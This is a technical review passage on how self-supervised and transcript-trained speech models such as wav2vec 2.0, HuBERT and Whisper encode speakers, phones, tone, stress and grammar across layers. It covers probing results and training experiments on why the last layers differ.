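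and repeated this for all 40 speaker directions. The error of a linear speaker probe rose from 0.45% to 82.3%, while the error of a phone probe hardly moved (25.2% to 25.4%). Some of this is easy to achieve, since merely subtracting each speaker's average vector raised the speaker error to 76.1%. With directions learned from 251 other people, the error reached 65.5%, so the probe still recognised the speaker from about a third of the frames.

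Mohamed and colleagues summarize the procedure in a single number, the cumulative residual variance (CRV). They flatten the phone averages along the speaker directions one at a time, starting with the largest, and plot the remaining phone variance against the share of speaker variance removed. CRV is the area under this curve. On the sheet of paper, if 90% of the speaker variance ran south–north and 10% ran west–east, along the phone line, the first removal would leave the phone variance unchanged and the second would eliminate it. The CRV would be 0.9, so an overlap with a minor speaker direction lowers it only slightly.

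All six trained models, including wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, had a high CRV. In an untrained CPC network, the two main speaker directions closely matched the two main phone directions, so training seems to separate speaker and phone directions in CPC. The evidence for this effect is weaker for the Transformers, because the untrained HuBERT also reached a fairly high CRV in its last layers.

Orthogonality is also a poor predictor of probe accuracy. Across all layers, its rank correlation with phone accuracy was 0.54, compared with 0.94 for a measure of how evenly the phone averages spread over their directions. No individual model showed a reliable link between orthogonality and speaker accuracy.

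Results from voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's, are consistent with this. *LinearVC* (Kamper, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025) achieved high-quality conversion just by rotating the vectors. It also split the vectors into a content part shared by all speakers and a linear transformation for each speaker, and needed only 100 dimensions for competitive results. *Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces* (2026) applied the same kind of split to WavLM and found that properties that vary over time mostly correlate with the content part and static ones with the speaker part. Pitch is hard to assign to either part because a speaker's average pitch is a property of their voice, but how the pitch moves depends on the utterance.

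### Tone, and the language of training

Liu and colleagues suggested that speaker and phone directions are orthogonal because speakers and phones vary independently in speech. Lexical tones provide a test of this explanation. In Mandarin, for example, the syllable "ma" means "mother" with a high level pitch and "horse" with a dipping one. If the explanation is right, tones should also have their own directions.

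Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, tested this with four base-size wav2vec 2.0 models, each trained on one of English, French, Mandarin or Vietnamese. They ran each model on all four languages and on Thai, averaged the frames of each phone or tone, and compared the results with those from an untrained network.

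Phone and tone accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle layers and fell in the final ones, regardless of the training language. Probes were more accurate when the model and the test speech shared a language, but this advantage appeared only from about layers 4 to 6 and was usually modest. It was largest for Vietnamese, possibly in part because the Vietnamese model was trained on 13,000 hours of audio, compared with 960 for the English model.

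Speaker accuracy was highest around layers 2 to 4 and lower in layers 5 to 9, with no advantage for a shared language. These results are a better guide to purely self-supervised wav2vec 2.0 than the single-frame result, because the English model here was not fine-tuned. The French model still did worse than the untrained network in layers 11 and 12. Gubian and colleagues found no explanation for the irregular scores at layer 11. One possible cause is the unmasked input, because Pasad and colleagues found that a similar irregularity in the last two layers disappeared when they masked the audio as in training.

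The speaker, phone and tone directions were largely orthogonal in every combination of languages. The tone directions overlapped with the speaker directions more than the phone directions did, as one might expect, since tone and the speaker's voice both affect pitch.

The orthogonality of tones and phones also varied slightly by language, with Mandarin highest, then Vietnamese, then Thai. Gubian and colleagues compared this order with how strongly consonants restrict the tones a syllable can have in each language. This dependence is weakest in Mandarin and strongest in Thai, as the hypothesis predicts. However, three languages would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six, and Gubian and colleagues call the evidence far from conclusive.

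### Stress, accent and tone peak in layers 8 and 9

de la Fuente and Jurafsky (2024), in *A layer-wise analysis of Mandarin and English suprasegmentals in SSL speech models*, compared tone with two English properties. Lexical stress distinguishes the noun "SUBject" from the verb "subJECT", while a pitch accent makes a word stand out in its sentence. They trained linear probes on single frames, gave all the frames of a syllable the same label, and tested on new speakers. The English came from telephone conversations and the Mandarin from read sentences. The table gives the best layers of base-size wav2vec 2.0 models trained on the language in question.

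| Property | Self-supervised only | After fine-tuning on transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| English stress | 8 | 9 |
| English pitch accent | 9 | 9 |
| Mandarin tone | 8 | 10 |

English and Mandarin models did about equally well at the output of the convolutional layers. Training on the matching language helped only in the Transformer layers. HuBERT and WavLM had profiles similar to wav2vec 2.0's but declined less in the last layers.

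Fine-tuning helped most with stress and tone, which distinguish words, even though neither English spelling nor Chinese characters mark them. Shen, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding of lexical tone in self-supervised models of spoken language*, found that fine-tuning made Mandarin tones easier to recover from a Mandarin model but harder from an English one, presumably because transcribing English doesn't require them.

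A probe could score well on these tasks even if the layer doesn't encode prosody, by recognising the word or syllable and inferring its usual tone or stress. To prevent this, Shen and colleagues tested only on syllables whose phoneme sequence was absent from the probe's training data. Probes on every layer of every model still outperformed classifiers trained on the F0 curve or on MFCCs. However, those classifiers received only 21 frames around the middle of the syllable, while a Transformer layer can draw on the whole sentence.

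Stress is harder to isolate. In *Word stress in self-supervised speech models*, Bentum, ten Bosch and Lentz (2025) probed four layers of XLS-R, a 24-layer multilingual wav2vec 2.0, on two-syllable words in five languages. Probes on layer 17 identified stress most accurately in all five, far better than duration, loudness, pitch and other acoustic cues combined. They did as well on Polish and Hungarian, where the acoustic cues to stress are weak, as on Dutch, English and German. But every Polish and Hungarian word in the data was stressed on the first syllable, so a probe that could tell a word's first vowel from its second would get a perfect score in those languages without any information about stress. Bentum and colleagues acknowledge this confound.

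### Pitch in hertz and pitch for this speaker

de la Fuente and Jurafsky also trained a regression to predict F0 in hertz. It did worst at layer 7, just below the layers where tone, stress and accent peak (apart from an isolated drop at layer 11 of the English model). They conclude that the models represent these categories abstractly and independently of how well they track F0.

That conclusion depends on measuring pitch in hertz. A frame at 150 Hz is high for a speaker whose median pitch is 110 Hz and low for one whose median is 210 Hz. Listeners need to judge pitch relative to the speaker's range to recognise a tone. According to *Normalization through Fine-tuning* (2025), they can do this for a stranger from one isolated vowel. A layer that encoded only the distance from the speaker's median would do badly in a test on hertz but might still do very well on tones.

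Tanibata and colleagues measured both kinds of pitch on the same recordings, using MLP probes on single frames and testing on six held-out speakers. In the relative task, a voiced frame is labelled high if its pitch is above the speaker's median and low otherwise. They also tested stress, using the average over each word. The table gives results from the end of training. F0 scores are $R^2$, the share of variance explained, and the others are F1, so only the shapes of the profiles can be compared across rows.

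| Task | HuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| F0 in hertz | 0.89 at layer 1, falling to 0.69 at layer 8 | 0.92 at layer 1, 0.68–0.77 in the middle layers |
| High or low for this speaker | best at layer 7 (0.85) | best at layer 5 (0.86) |
| Position of stress | best at layer 7 (0.87) | best at layer 8 (0.88), 0.64 at the top |

On the relative task, all twelve layers of both models scored between about 0.80 and 0.86. The middle layers therefore lose some information about pitch in hertz but keep all the information about whether it is high for the speaker. As a result, no single layer is best for every prosodic task. The lowest layers are best for tasks that need the raw value, such as measuring F0. Nearly any layer works for tasks that need a value relative to the speaker, but if the value also depends on neighbouring syllables or on the word, the best layers tend to be in the middle or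 higher.

Probes for tone and stress could rely on relative pitch, which weakens the claim that tone and stress are independent of pitch tracking. But the encoding of relative pitch varies too little across layers to explain why the encoding of tone and stress peaks where it does. Something else must improve towards layer 8, perhaps information about the surrounding syllables or the word's identity.

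The stress scores come from only 4.6 minutes of speech by ten people, which is too little for the difference between layers 7 and 8 to be meaningful. The relative pitch scores also call for caution, because the best layer had already reached 0.74 after only 100 training steps. Tanibata and colleagues did not include a control trained on non-speech audio, and they leave open how much of the relative pitch score comes from the architecture and the input.

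### Comparing prosody without a probe

*Prosodic ABX* (Sun, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) uses distances between recordings instead of trained probes. One speaker says both words in a pair such as "SUBject" and "subJECT", and a second speaker says one of them. The model passes if the second speaker's recording is closer to the matching word. Because the speakers differ, a similar pitch in hertz helps little. An alignment procedure stretches one recording to fit the other while keeping the frames in order, so the shape of a pitch movement affects the result.

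The table gives percentage error rates for human listeners and for 17 self-supervised models, each at its best layer. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

| Contrast | Native listeners | Models |
|---|---|---|
| English stress | 29 | 26 or lower |
| Japanese pitch accent | 9 | 19 or higher |
| Mandarin tone | 2 | 5 or higher |

All the models distinguished English stress, Japanese pitch accent and Mandarin tone better than spectrograms and MFCCs did. They outperformed people only on English stress, where both did best on words such as "project", in which one vowel weakens when it loses its stress. A weakened vowel is a different phone, so the success on stress comes partly from distinguishing phones. The Japanese and Mandarin contrasts depend more on pitch alone, and the models did worse on them than native listeners.

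Sun and colleagues normally extracted each word from the audio before running the model. For Japanese, they also ran the model on whole sentences and extracted the word's frames afterwards. This lowered the error at the best layer by a median of 9.4 percentage points, and the surrounding sentence tended to help more in deeper layers.

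## Whisper and other models trained on transcripts

Whisper, which learns from transcripts, differs most clearly from wav2vec 2.0 in the last layers. Phone probes on wav2vec 2.0 lose accuracy near the top of the network, while on Whisper's encoder they improve until about the middle and then mostly level off. This difference is hard to attribute to the transcripts because the two models also differ in other ways.

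### Phones, words and voices in Whisper's encoder

The thesis *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* applies the CCA method to Whisper. Phone scores peak in the middle of the encoder and then dip slightly, while word scores rise until the last layer. Similarity to the encoder's input falls throughout the encoder, whereas in wav2vec 2.0 it falls and then rises again.

Text isn't necessary for that steady fall, since the thesis also finds it in AV-HuBERT and FaST-VGS, which learn from lip movements and pictures, respectively. Like Whisper, both models have a training target that comes at least partly from outside the audio.

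Muthu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Speech Condition Effects in Dysarthric ASR*, probed Whisper small on Mandarin. They trained a small network on each layer to output the sequence of phonemes and tones, using recordings of people with dysarthria. They then tested these networks on new speakers and on synthetic versions of the same sentences. The table gives the errors at layer 12 and in Whisper's own transcripts.

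| Test speech | Phoneme and tone error of the probe | Character error of Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| Original dysarthric speech | 66% | 90% |
| Synthetic, imitating the speaker | 26% | 36% |
| Synthetic, neutral voice | 4% | 30% |

In all three conditions, the probe's error fell quickly up to about layer 6 and then changed little. The probe combines neighbouring frames, so if phone information moved to nearby frames, the probe could miss a decline that a single-frame probe would detect.

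In the last row, the probe recovers nearly all the sounds, yet Whisper still gets 30% of the characters wrong, so a model may not make good use of the information a probe can decode. Some of that gap probably comes from spelling, since many Mandarin characters sound alike.

Muthu and colleagues also adapted Whisper to dysarthric speech with LoRA. Adapting only layer 7 performed within 6.67% (relative) of adapting the whole encoder, and they link this to the layers where phoneme information matures. The evidence for layer 7 in particular is weak, because its character error rate was 68.6%, compared with 71.5% for layer 8, and each figure varied by about 8 points between training runs.

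Whisper's layers also encode a lot that a transcript leaves out. In *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026), a linear probe on Whisper large-v2 classified seven speaking styles with 51% accuracy at layer 0 and 83% at the last layer. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports similar rises for the speaker's gender, from 55.5% at layer 0 to 94.6% at layer 25, and for whether a recording is noisy, from 58.4% at layer 0 to 90.0% at layer 27. A probe score that rises with depth is therefore weak evidence that Whisper's encoder is turning sound into text.

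### Consonants that speakers drop

English speakers sometimes drop the last consonant of a cluster, so "test" becomes [tes]. This is common in African American English, where it follows regular patterns. If a speaker drops the final stop of both "mint" and "mind", both words end in the phone [n], but the intended phonemes are still /nt/ and /nd/. A layer would represent the two endings differently if it encoded the intended phonemes, but not if it encoded only the pronounced consonants.

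*Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (Mojarad and Tang, June 2026) compares wav2vec 2.0 Base with Whisper small, using 6,760 word tokens from recordings of African American speakers in Washington and Detroit. The words end in one of seven clusters, mostly /st/, /nd/ and /nt/, and speakers dropped the final stop in about half the tokens. The dataset excludes past-tense forms such as "bussed", in which the final stop is the past-tense ending.

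For each layer, they averaged the frames of the cluster and trained an MLP with 200 hidden units, always testing on new speakers. One task was to detect whether the speaker had dropped the stop. The other was to tell /nt/ from /nd/ after training only on the [n] of words with a dropped stop and testing on words pronounced in full.

| Task | wav2vec 2.0 Base | Whisper small |
|---|---|---|
| Was the stop dropped? | mostly 70–80%; best at layer 5, rises again at layer 9, declines after layer 10 | mostly 70–80%; rises, then levels off |
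| /nt/ or /nd/? | 93.5% at layer 9, with a sharp fall after layer 10 | 95% at layer 9, then a moderate fall and a plateau |

Mojarad and Tang conclude that both models represent the reduced words as systematic variants of the full ones. They think the first task is hard because the two forms have such similar representations in the models' layers.

Labeling errors could also explain those lower scores. An automatic aligner labeled whether each speaker had dropped the stop by choosing which of two dictionary pronunciations better matched the recording. Any mistakes it made would limit the accuracy a probe could reach, however well a layer separated the two forms.

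The averaging could also have made the first task too easy, because only the full pronunciations had frames from a stop. Mojarad and Tang therefore trained probes on just the first consonant of every token. Accuracy was still high, and it rose as they included more of that consonant. Information about the missing stop is therefore available before the point where the stop would have come. This information may be in the sound itself, since speakers can pronounce a consonant differently when they are about to make a stop.

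The high scores on the second task don't establish that the models restore a phoneme. The training and test data had different speakers but the same words, so a probe could recognise "want" from its context and output /nt/ because it had learned to pair the two. In wav2vec 2.0, the best layer for this task is close to layers 7 and 8, where Huo and Dunbar's probes identified words best. The vowel could also indicate the answer, as it does in "cup" and "cub". Mojarad and Tang's control with shuffled labels rules out neither possibility. A test on words absent from the training data would at least rule out memorised words.

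Wherever this information comes from, both models encode it to about the same degree, and it peaks at the same layer in each. A model can evidently learn to encode it without transcripts. The two profiles differ clearly only after the peak.

### From the pronounced sound to the intended one

Speakers also change consonants instead of dropping them. In "clean pan", the /n/ often becomes [m] because the lips are already closing for the [p]. In *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models*, Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024) ran such phrases through a 12-layer wav2vec 2.0 fine-tuned to output letters. They trained linear probes on TIMIT to tell /n/ from /m/ and applied them to the changed consonant at every layer.

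When the model wrote "clean", the probes favoured [m] in the early and middle layers and /n/ in the later ones. When it wrote "cleam", they favoured [m] throughout. So in the successful cases, the earlier layers reflect the sound the speaker made, and the later layers reflect the sound the speaker intended.

Pouw and colleagues repeated the test on the version without fine-tuning. The results were similar except in the final layers, where the probabilities for the different kinds of phrase converged instead of moving apart. This comparison is the most informative about the effect of transcripts, because the two versions share an architecture and a first round of training. It suggests that self-supervised training already produces the shift towards the intended sound, and that fine-tuning preserves it up to the output. The main effect of transcripts thus appears to be near the top of the network,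 as in the fine-tuning results of Pasad and colleagues.

Knowledge of words also seems to affect what the model corrects. It corrected the nonword "cleam" far more often than the real word "rum" in "a quick rum picks you up", where the speaker had intended "run". An earlier sentence about starting the day with a burst of activity didn't help. The model gave the intended sound an average probability of 0.14 after such a sentence and 0.17 without one. In a brief test, Whisper corrected more of these changes overall, but earlier sentences had no effect on it either.

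### Noise or silence in place of a sound

People often hear a missing speech sound as present if noise fills the gap, but not if the gap is silent. *Under the Hood* (Gessinger, Shams and Carson-Berndsen, 2025) tested whether two speech recognisers behave the same way. One was a 24-layer wav2vec 2.0, pretrained on 60,000 hours of audio and fine-tuned on 960 hours with transcripts. The other was Whisper large-v3, which has a 32-layer encoder and was trained on five million hours. Both models had learned from transcripts, but only wav2vec 2.0 had first learned to fill in masked audio.

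One woman recorded 30 words, such as "taxonomy", and 30 invented words, such as "nastonomy". The members of each pair share their last two syllables. Gessinger and colleagues altered one sound at the start of the final syllable, which was always [m], [n], [l] or the English r. They did this in four ways:

- They added noise over the sound.
- They replaced the sound with noise.
- They replaced it with silence, cutting widely enough to remove most traces of it from the neighbouring sounds.
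- They replaced it with silence but left those traces in.

They then averaged the frames of the altered stretch and applied three MLP probes trained on TIMIT, one each for place of articulation, manner of articulation and voicing.

In both models, added noise did the least damage, silence did more, and replacing the sound with noise did the most. People show the reverse pattern for noise and silence. The probes did better when traces of the sound remained in its neighbours. When noise replaced the sound, most of the errors were fricatives such as [s] (74% for wav2vec 2.0 and 56% for Whisper). The models' layers seem to represent the noise as a speech sound, while people treat it as something covering one.

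Probes on wav2vec 2.0 did better overall than probes on Whisper, though the two models tied on place and manner when noise was merely added. For both models, accuracy on all three properties rose from the early to the middle layers and again from the middle to the late layers. For manner, the odds of a correct answer (correct answers divided by wrong ones) were about nine times as high for wav2vec 2.0 as for Whisper in the early layers, but only 1.4 times as high in the late layers. On the full set of English phonemes, probes did best at layer 16 of 24 in wav2vec 2.0 and layer 26 of 32 in Whisper, though results at the surrounding layers were almost the same.

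For wav2vec 2.0, the odds of correctly identifying place of articulation were 1.8 times as high in real words as in invented ones, and the odds for manner were 2.5 times as high. Whisper showed no such advantage for real words. Gessinger and colleagues suggest that this difference comes from the models' output units. Whisper outputs pieces of words, and an invented word such as "nastonomy" may consist of familiar pieces.

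Whisper may also apply what it has learned about words mainly in the decoder. Gessinger and colleagues cite an earlier study of French homophones, which found the information needed to tell them apart in wav2vec 2.0's middle layers, but in Whisper's decoder and the decoder's links to the encoder. This is compatible with word scores that rise to the end of Whisper's encoder, because the encoder can distinguish one word's string of sounds from another's without favouring strings that are real words.

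The evidence that either model restores missing sounds is weaker than it looks. All the altered sounds are voiced, so a probe that always predicted "voiced" would be right every time. In 47 of the 60 items the sound is also alveolar (made at the ridge behind the upper teeth), as are the most common consonants in TIMIT, so a probe with no information about the missing sound might well predict "voiced" and "alveolar". Manner is a better test because the items are split evenly between nasals and other sounds.

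The statistical analysis also averages the effect of real words over all conditions, including the unaltered recordings, so it doesn't establish that knowing the word helps to fill a gap. Wav2vec 2.0's overall advantage may come from its masked pretraining, which required something close to filling gaps. Gessinger and colleagues propose testing the version without fine-tuning, which would help to separate the effect of pretraining from that of the transcripts.

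### Sentences and the last layers

In *Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked at larger units in 16 models. They synthesised pairs of sentences that differ in one word or ending, such as "The hospital appreciates Claire" and "The hospitals appreciates Claire". A linear probe classified each sentence as acceptable or unacceptable from a layer's representations, averaged over the whole sentence.

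In wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, accuracy peaked partway through the layers and dropped sharply in the final few. In Whisper and the audio encoders of two language models, it levelled off or kept rising. But at their best layers, the self-supervised models, which were trained without transcripts, matched or beat the speech recognisers on grammar and meaning.

Huo and Dunbar's phone probes stay accurate up to HuBERT's last layer. Together, the two results suggest that HuBERT's last layers lose information about the sentence but keep information about sounds. This comparison is tentative because one study used sentence averages and the other used single frames.

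The results don't fit a simple progression from small units to large ones. Probes could decode word order and similar syntax from the lower-middle layers, but could decode contrasts that depend on an ending, such as "hospital" and "hospitals", only near the top. Averaging over a sentence's frames may contribute to this, since the [z] of "hospitals" takes up only a few of them.

Models trained on transcripts don't all share one profile either. He and colleagues also calculated a score that adjusts for what an untrained copy can do:

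$$\text{score} = A_{\text{trained}} \cdot \left(1 + \frac{0.5 - A_{\text{untrained}}}{0.5}\right)$$

$A$ is the probe's accuracy. If it is 0.9 on the trained network and 0.6 on the untrained one, the score is 0.72. Whisper's score still rises up to its last layer, but the scores of the other speech recognisers decline towards the end. The others appear to be two models trained on LibriSpeech, which is far smaller and more uniform than Whisper's training data. Training on transcripts is therefore not enough to produce the rise seen in Whisper. The language models' encoders add little independent support, since at least one of them started from Whisper's weights.

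### What each comparison holds constant

| Comparison | Same | Different |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base and Whisper small (Mojarad and Tang) | 12 layers of 768 numbers | audio, languages, input, training task, decoder |
| Fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 Large and Whisper large-v3 (Gessinger and colleagues) | training on transcripts | audio, languages, input, number of layers, masked pretraining, decoder |
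| wav2vec 2.0 before and after fine-tuning (Pouw and colleagues) | architecture, input, pretraining | transcripts and additional training |

Mojarad and Tang attribute differences between their two models to the pretraining strategy because the encoders match in depth and width. But Whisper's pretraining also used far more audio and included 125,000 hours of translation into English, either of which could affect the profile.

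The top layers of the two models also differ in how close they are to the training target. In wav2vec 2.0, the top layer has to match the target almost directly. The top layer of Whisper's encoder feeds a decoder that produces the text, so it is only partway through the full network. That alone may explain why the encoder's plateau resembles the middle layers of wav2vec 2.0.

Testing conditions also favour Whisper, because researchers usually run both models on unmasked audio, which matches Whisper's training but not wav2vec 2.0's. This may explain part of the gap in the top layers, since masking the audio raised the phone scores of wav2vec 2.0's last two layers in Pasad and colleagues' 2021 study.

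Tanibata and colleagues trained their own HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 models with the same backbone and the same 960 hours of audio. In wav2vec 2.0, phoneme scores fell from 0.83 at layer 8 to 0.72 and 0.69 in the last two layers, a larger drop than in HuBERT. Even though the models were closely matched, Tanibata and colleagues do not attribute this difference to the training objective, because HuBERT also changes its targets between training rounds.

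Fine-tuning comes closest to isolating the effect of transcripts, but it shows only what they add to a network that has already learned from audio. To measure their effect from the start of training, researchers would have to train two copies of the same encoder from scratch on the same recordings, one to predict masked audio and the other to predict text.

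## Training experiments that test why the layers differ

Phone and word scores drop in the last layers of wav2vec 2.0 but stay high in those of HuBERT. In 2025 and 2026, three groups investigated why by training models that differ in one respect at a time. Their results suggest that the training targets are responsible. The drop appears when a model learns to predict labels based on simple acoustic features, and mostly disappears when the labels come from the middle layer of an earlier model. The form of the loss, long suspected to be the main cause, makes little difference.

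### Why published models can't settle the question

Huo and Dunbar's phone probe scores fall ten points between layers 10 and 11 of the published wav2vec 2.0 Base. The contrastive loss, which trains the network to pick the right target from a set that includes negatives, is an obvious possible cause. Comparing wav2vec 2.0 (Baevski and colleagues) with HuBERT (Hsu and colleagues) can't isolate the effect of the loss, because their training recipes differ in many other ways.

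| | wav2vec 2.0 Base | HuBERT Base |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates for each masked frame | the right code and 100 negatives | the full list of clusters |
| Source of the targets | convolutional layers | MFCCs, then layer 6 of the first-round model |
| When the targets change | throughout training | only between rounds |
| Updates | 400,000 | 250,000, then 400,000 for a new model |
| Audio per update | about 96 minutes | at most 47 minutes |
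| Frames that start a masked run | 6.5% | 8% |
| Extra loss for even use of the codebooks | yes | no |

Comparing more published models doesn't help much to explain why the layers differ. In the eleven-model study by Pasad and colleagues, the models that predict codes from the convolutional layers all use a contrastive loss, and the models that predict clusters from a middle layer all use a classification loss. A difference between the two groups could therefore come from either the loss or the targets.

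An earlier study, *Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chung, Belinkov and Glass, 2020), suggested that the training objective was important. It found that models with the same objective had more similar representations than models with the same architecture. However, Pasad and colleagues pointed out that the study did not look at trends across layers or compare different kinds of masked prediction.

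### HuBERT with the loss of wav2vec 2.0

Huo and Dunbar separated the two factors by giving HuBERT a contrastive loss. This loss follows the same formula as HuBERT's usual loss and differs only in the candidates compared with the correct target. Huo and Dunbar trained six models on the 960 hours of LibriSpeech and used an untrained HuBERT as a baseline.

| Model | Loss | Targets | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
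| HuBERT, round 1 | classification | 100 clusters of MFCCs | 250,000 |
| Contrastive HuBERT, round 1 | contrastive | the same | 250,000 |
| HuBERT, round 2 | classification | 500 clusters of layer 6 of the round-1 HuBERT | 250,000 |
| Contrastive HuBERT, round 2 | contrastive | the same | 250,000 |
| HuBERT, round 3 | classification | 500 clusters of layer 9 of the round-2 HuBERT | 250,000 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | contrastive | codes that it learns during training | 500,000 |

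They then computed CCA scores, which measure how strongly a layer correlates with a set of labels, for phones, words and speakers. The number of training rounds changed the scores a lot from the middle layers upwards. Within a round, the choice of loss had no comparable effect.

| Score | Round 1, either loss | Round 2, either loss | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | falls sharply after layer 9 | no sharp fall | about the same as round 2 |
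| Words | peaks at about 0.6 in layers 6 and 7, then falls almost to its starting level | peaks at about 0.66 in layer 9, then falls much less | higher peak and higher last layers |
| Speakers | highest in the last layers | drops in the last layers | drops further |

The long wav2vec 2.0 run tests whether total training time could explain the result. A second-round model trains for 250,000 updates, but it also benefits indirectly from the 250,000 updates of the model that supplied its labels. After 500,000 updates, wav2vec 2.0 still resembled the first-round models.

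The speaker result seems to contradict Mohamed and colleagues' finding that speaker probes did worse on the later layers of wav2vec 2.0 than on an untrained network. But those probes used only one frame, while Huo and Dunbar averaged over each utterance, which can separate speakers whose single frames overlap.

### Other possible explanations

The second round changes both the number of clusters and their source. Unlike Huo and Dunbar, Hsu and colleagues trained a model on 500 clusters of MFCCs. They trained models on different labels for 100,000 steps, fine-tuned each on ten hours of transcribed speech, and measured word errors on the harder LibriSpeech development set.

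| Labels | Clusters | Word error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MFCCs | 50 | 18.7 |
| MFCCs | 100 | 17.9 |
| MFCCs | 500 | 18.4 |
| Layer 6 of the round-1 model | 500 | 11.9 |
| Layer 9 of the round-2 model | 500 | 10.8 |

The recogniser's error depended greatly on the source of the labels and hardly at all on the number of MFCC clusters. Longer training also reduced the error, which fell to 11.7% after 800,000 steps with 100 MFCC clusters. Training on layer 6 labels reached about the same error after 100,000 steps. Even with the 250,000 steps needed to produce those labels, the total was less than half as many steps. These figures describe a fine-tuned recogniser and not the profile across layers, so they make the cluster count an unlikely explanation for the differences between layers but don't rule it out.

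The two losses may also be similar in this experiment. The first round has only 100 clusters, so 100 negatives from the same utterance will often include most of the clusters that occur in it, and the contrastive loss comes close to choosing among all the clusters. Wav2vec 2.0, by contrast, has 102,400 possible codes. The second round is a better test because 100 negatives can cover at most about a fifth of the other 499 clusters, and the loss made little difference in that round too.

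Both second-round models learned from the same labels, which came from the standard first-round HuBERT. This design isolates the effect of the loss, but it does not test whether a contrastive first-round model would supply equally good labels.

### The same pattern in other HuBERT models

*Are discrete units necessary for Spoken Language Modeling?* (Nguyen, Sagot and Dupoux, 2022) compared three rounds of HuBERT training using ABX error, which is lower when a layer separates phones better.

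| HuBERT | Error of the targets | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 27.9 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 9.1 |
| Round 2 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Round 3 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 3.8 |

The error at layer 3 hardly changes from round to round, while the error at layer 12 falls by more than half after the first round. Although the third round's labels came from layer 12 of the previous model instead of layer 9, it brings no further gain at layer 12, which agrees with the phone scores of Huo and Dunbar. In every round, the best layer separates phones better than the labels the model learned to predict.

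*DC-Spin* (2024) reports that HuBERT Base has its lowest ABX error at layer 10, while the Large and X-Large versions have theirs at the last layer. It attributes this difference to the larger models' training on clusters from layer 9 of the Base model. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because third-round models of different sizes showed similar trends.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that the form of the loss can matter. They trained Transformers on clustered features from CPC, a network that predicts upcoming frames, and had them predict the original continuous features. With the same inputs and targets, the error at layer 12 was 5.4% with a contrastive loss, 3.7% with a squared-difference loss and 11.0% with an absolute-difference loss. Huo and Dunbar limit their conclusion to base-size HuBERT-like models and to phones, words and speakers.

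### Why the targets affect the last layers most

Huo and Dunbar propose that the middle layers build abstractions that help with prediction, and that the last layers convert them into the form the targets require. In the first round, the targets are clusters of MFCCs, which match phones poorly, so the last layers have to bring back acoustic detail. Hsu and colleagues had similarly suggested that the last layers of the first-round model learn to mimic bad labels. In the second round, the targets already reflect the abstractions of a middle layer, so the last layers have less to convert.

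They suggest two reasons why speaker information declines. One is that MFCCs help separate what someone says from their voice. The other is that each training recording contains a single speaker, so the network never compares voices directly. Sicherman and Adi's results cast doubt on the first reason, since their 200 clusters of MFCCs matched speakers better than phonemes, while clusters of HuBERT's vectors matched phonemes far better than speakers. The second reason can't explain a difference between rounds, because the recordings are the same in each. A simpler explanation is that a first-round model needs more information about the voice to predict its targets than a second-round model does.

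Another experiment changed where in the network the loss applies. *Self-Supervised Learning for speech recognition with Intermediate layer supervision* (2021) describes a HuBERT-style model that also predicts its targets from some intermediate layers. When k-means sorted each layer's vectors into 500 clusters, knowing the cluster removed over 60% of the uncertainty about the phone from layer 2 upwards. In ordinary HuBERT, this was true only from layer 5 upwards. Applying the loss to intermediate layers can therefore make phone information prominent earlier in a twelve-layer network than it usually is.

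### Six models trained on Dutch

de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, made a similar comparison in another language and followed it over the course of training. They trained two wav2vec 2.0 models, two first-round HuBERTs and two second-round HuBERTs on the same 831 hours of Dutch. The two models of each kind started from different random weights. The tests cover nine levels of structure and use a checkpoint from every 1,000 steps, up to step 100,000.

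| Level | Test |
|---|---|
| Acoustics | Do distances between vectors match distances between MFCCs? |
| Phones, syllables, syllable types, words, parts of speech | Do members of a category cluster together, in directions chosen with the help of labels? |
| Word meaning | Do distances match those between word vectors learned from text? |
| Homophones | Is a word closer to itself than to a different word with the same pronunciation? |
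| Sentence structure | Can a linear projection recover which words depend on which? |

The researchers kept the test recordings out of the training data. These recordings all come from one male audiobook reader, so differences between speakers can't affect the scores, but the results may not hold as well for other voices.

At 100,000 steps, scores for acoustics, phones and syllables peaked one after another in the earlier layers of wav2vec 2.0 and the first-round HuBERT, and most word and sentence properties peaked together at layer 7. In the second-round HuBERT, scores for phones, syllables and words stayed high through the final layer, while those for meaning and grammar peaked in earlier layers and dropped in the final one. The first-round HuBERT has the same loss as the second-round model but a layer profile like that of wav2vec 2.0, which supports Huo and Dunbar's conclusion with new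 data and a second set of starting weights.

The second-round model also had higher peak scores than the first-round one at every level beyond acoustics. Its labels came from layer 6 of the first-round model, which did no better on parts of speech and sentence structure than a network trained on non-speech sounds. So predicting better labels seems to make the network learn structure that the labels themselves barely reflect.

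### The order in which structure appears

The non-speech baseline is a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 900 hours of environmental sound. During training, the acoustic score of the Dutch wav2vec 2.0 rose sharply in the first 10,000 steps and then stayed fairly stable. Most other scores overtook the baseline at around 10,000 steps, but parts of speech did so at around 25,000 and sentence structure at around 50,000. The layer where each score peaked settled between 10,000 and 50,000 steps and didn't shift much afterwards. Training for another 100,000 steps consistently improved only the sentence-structure score.

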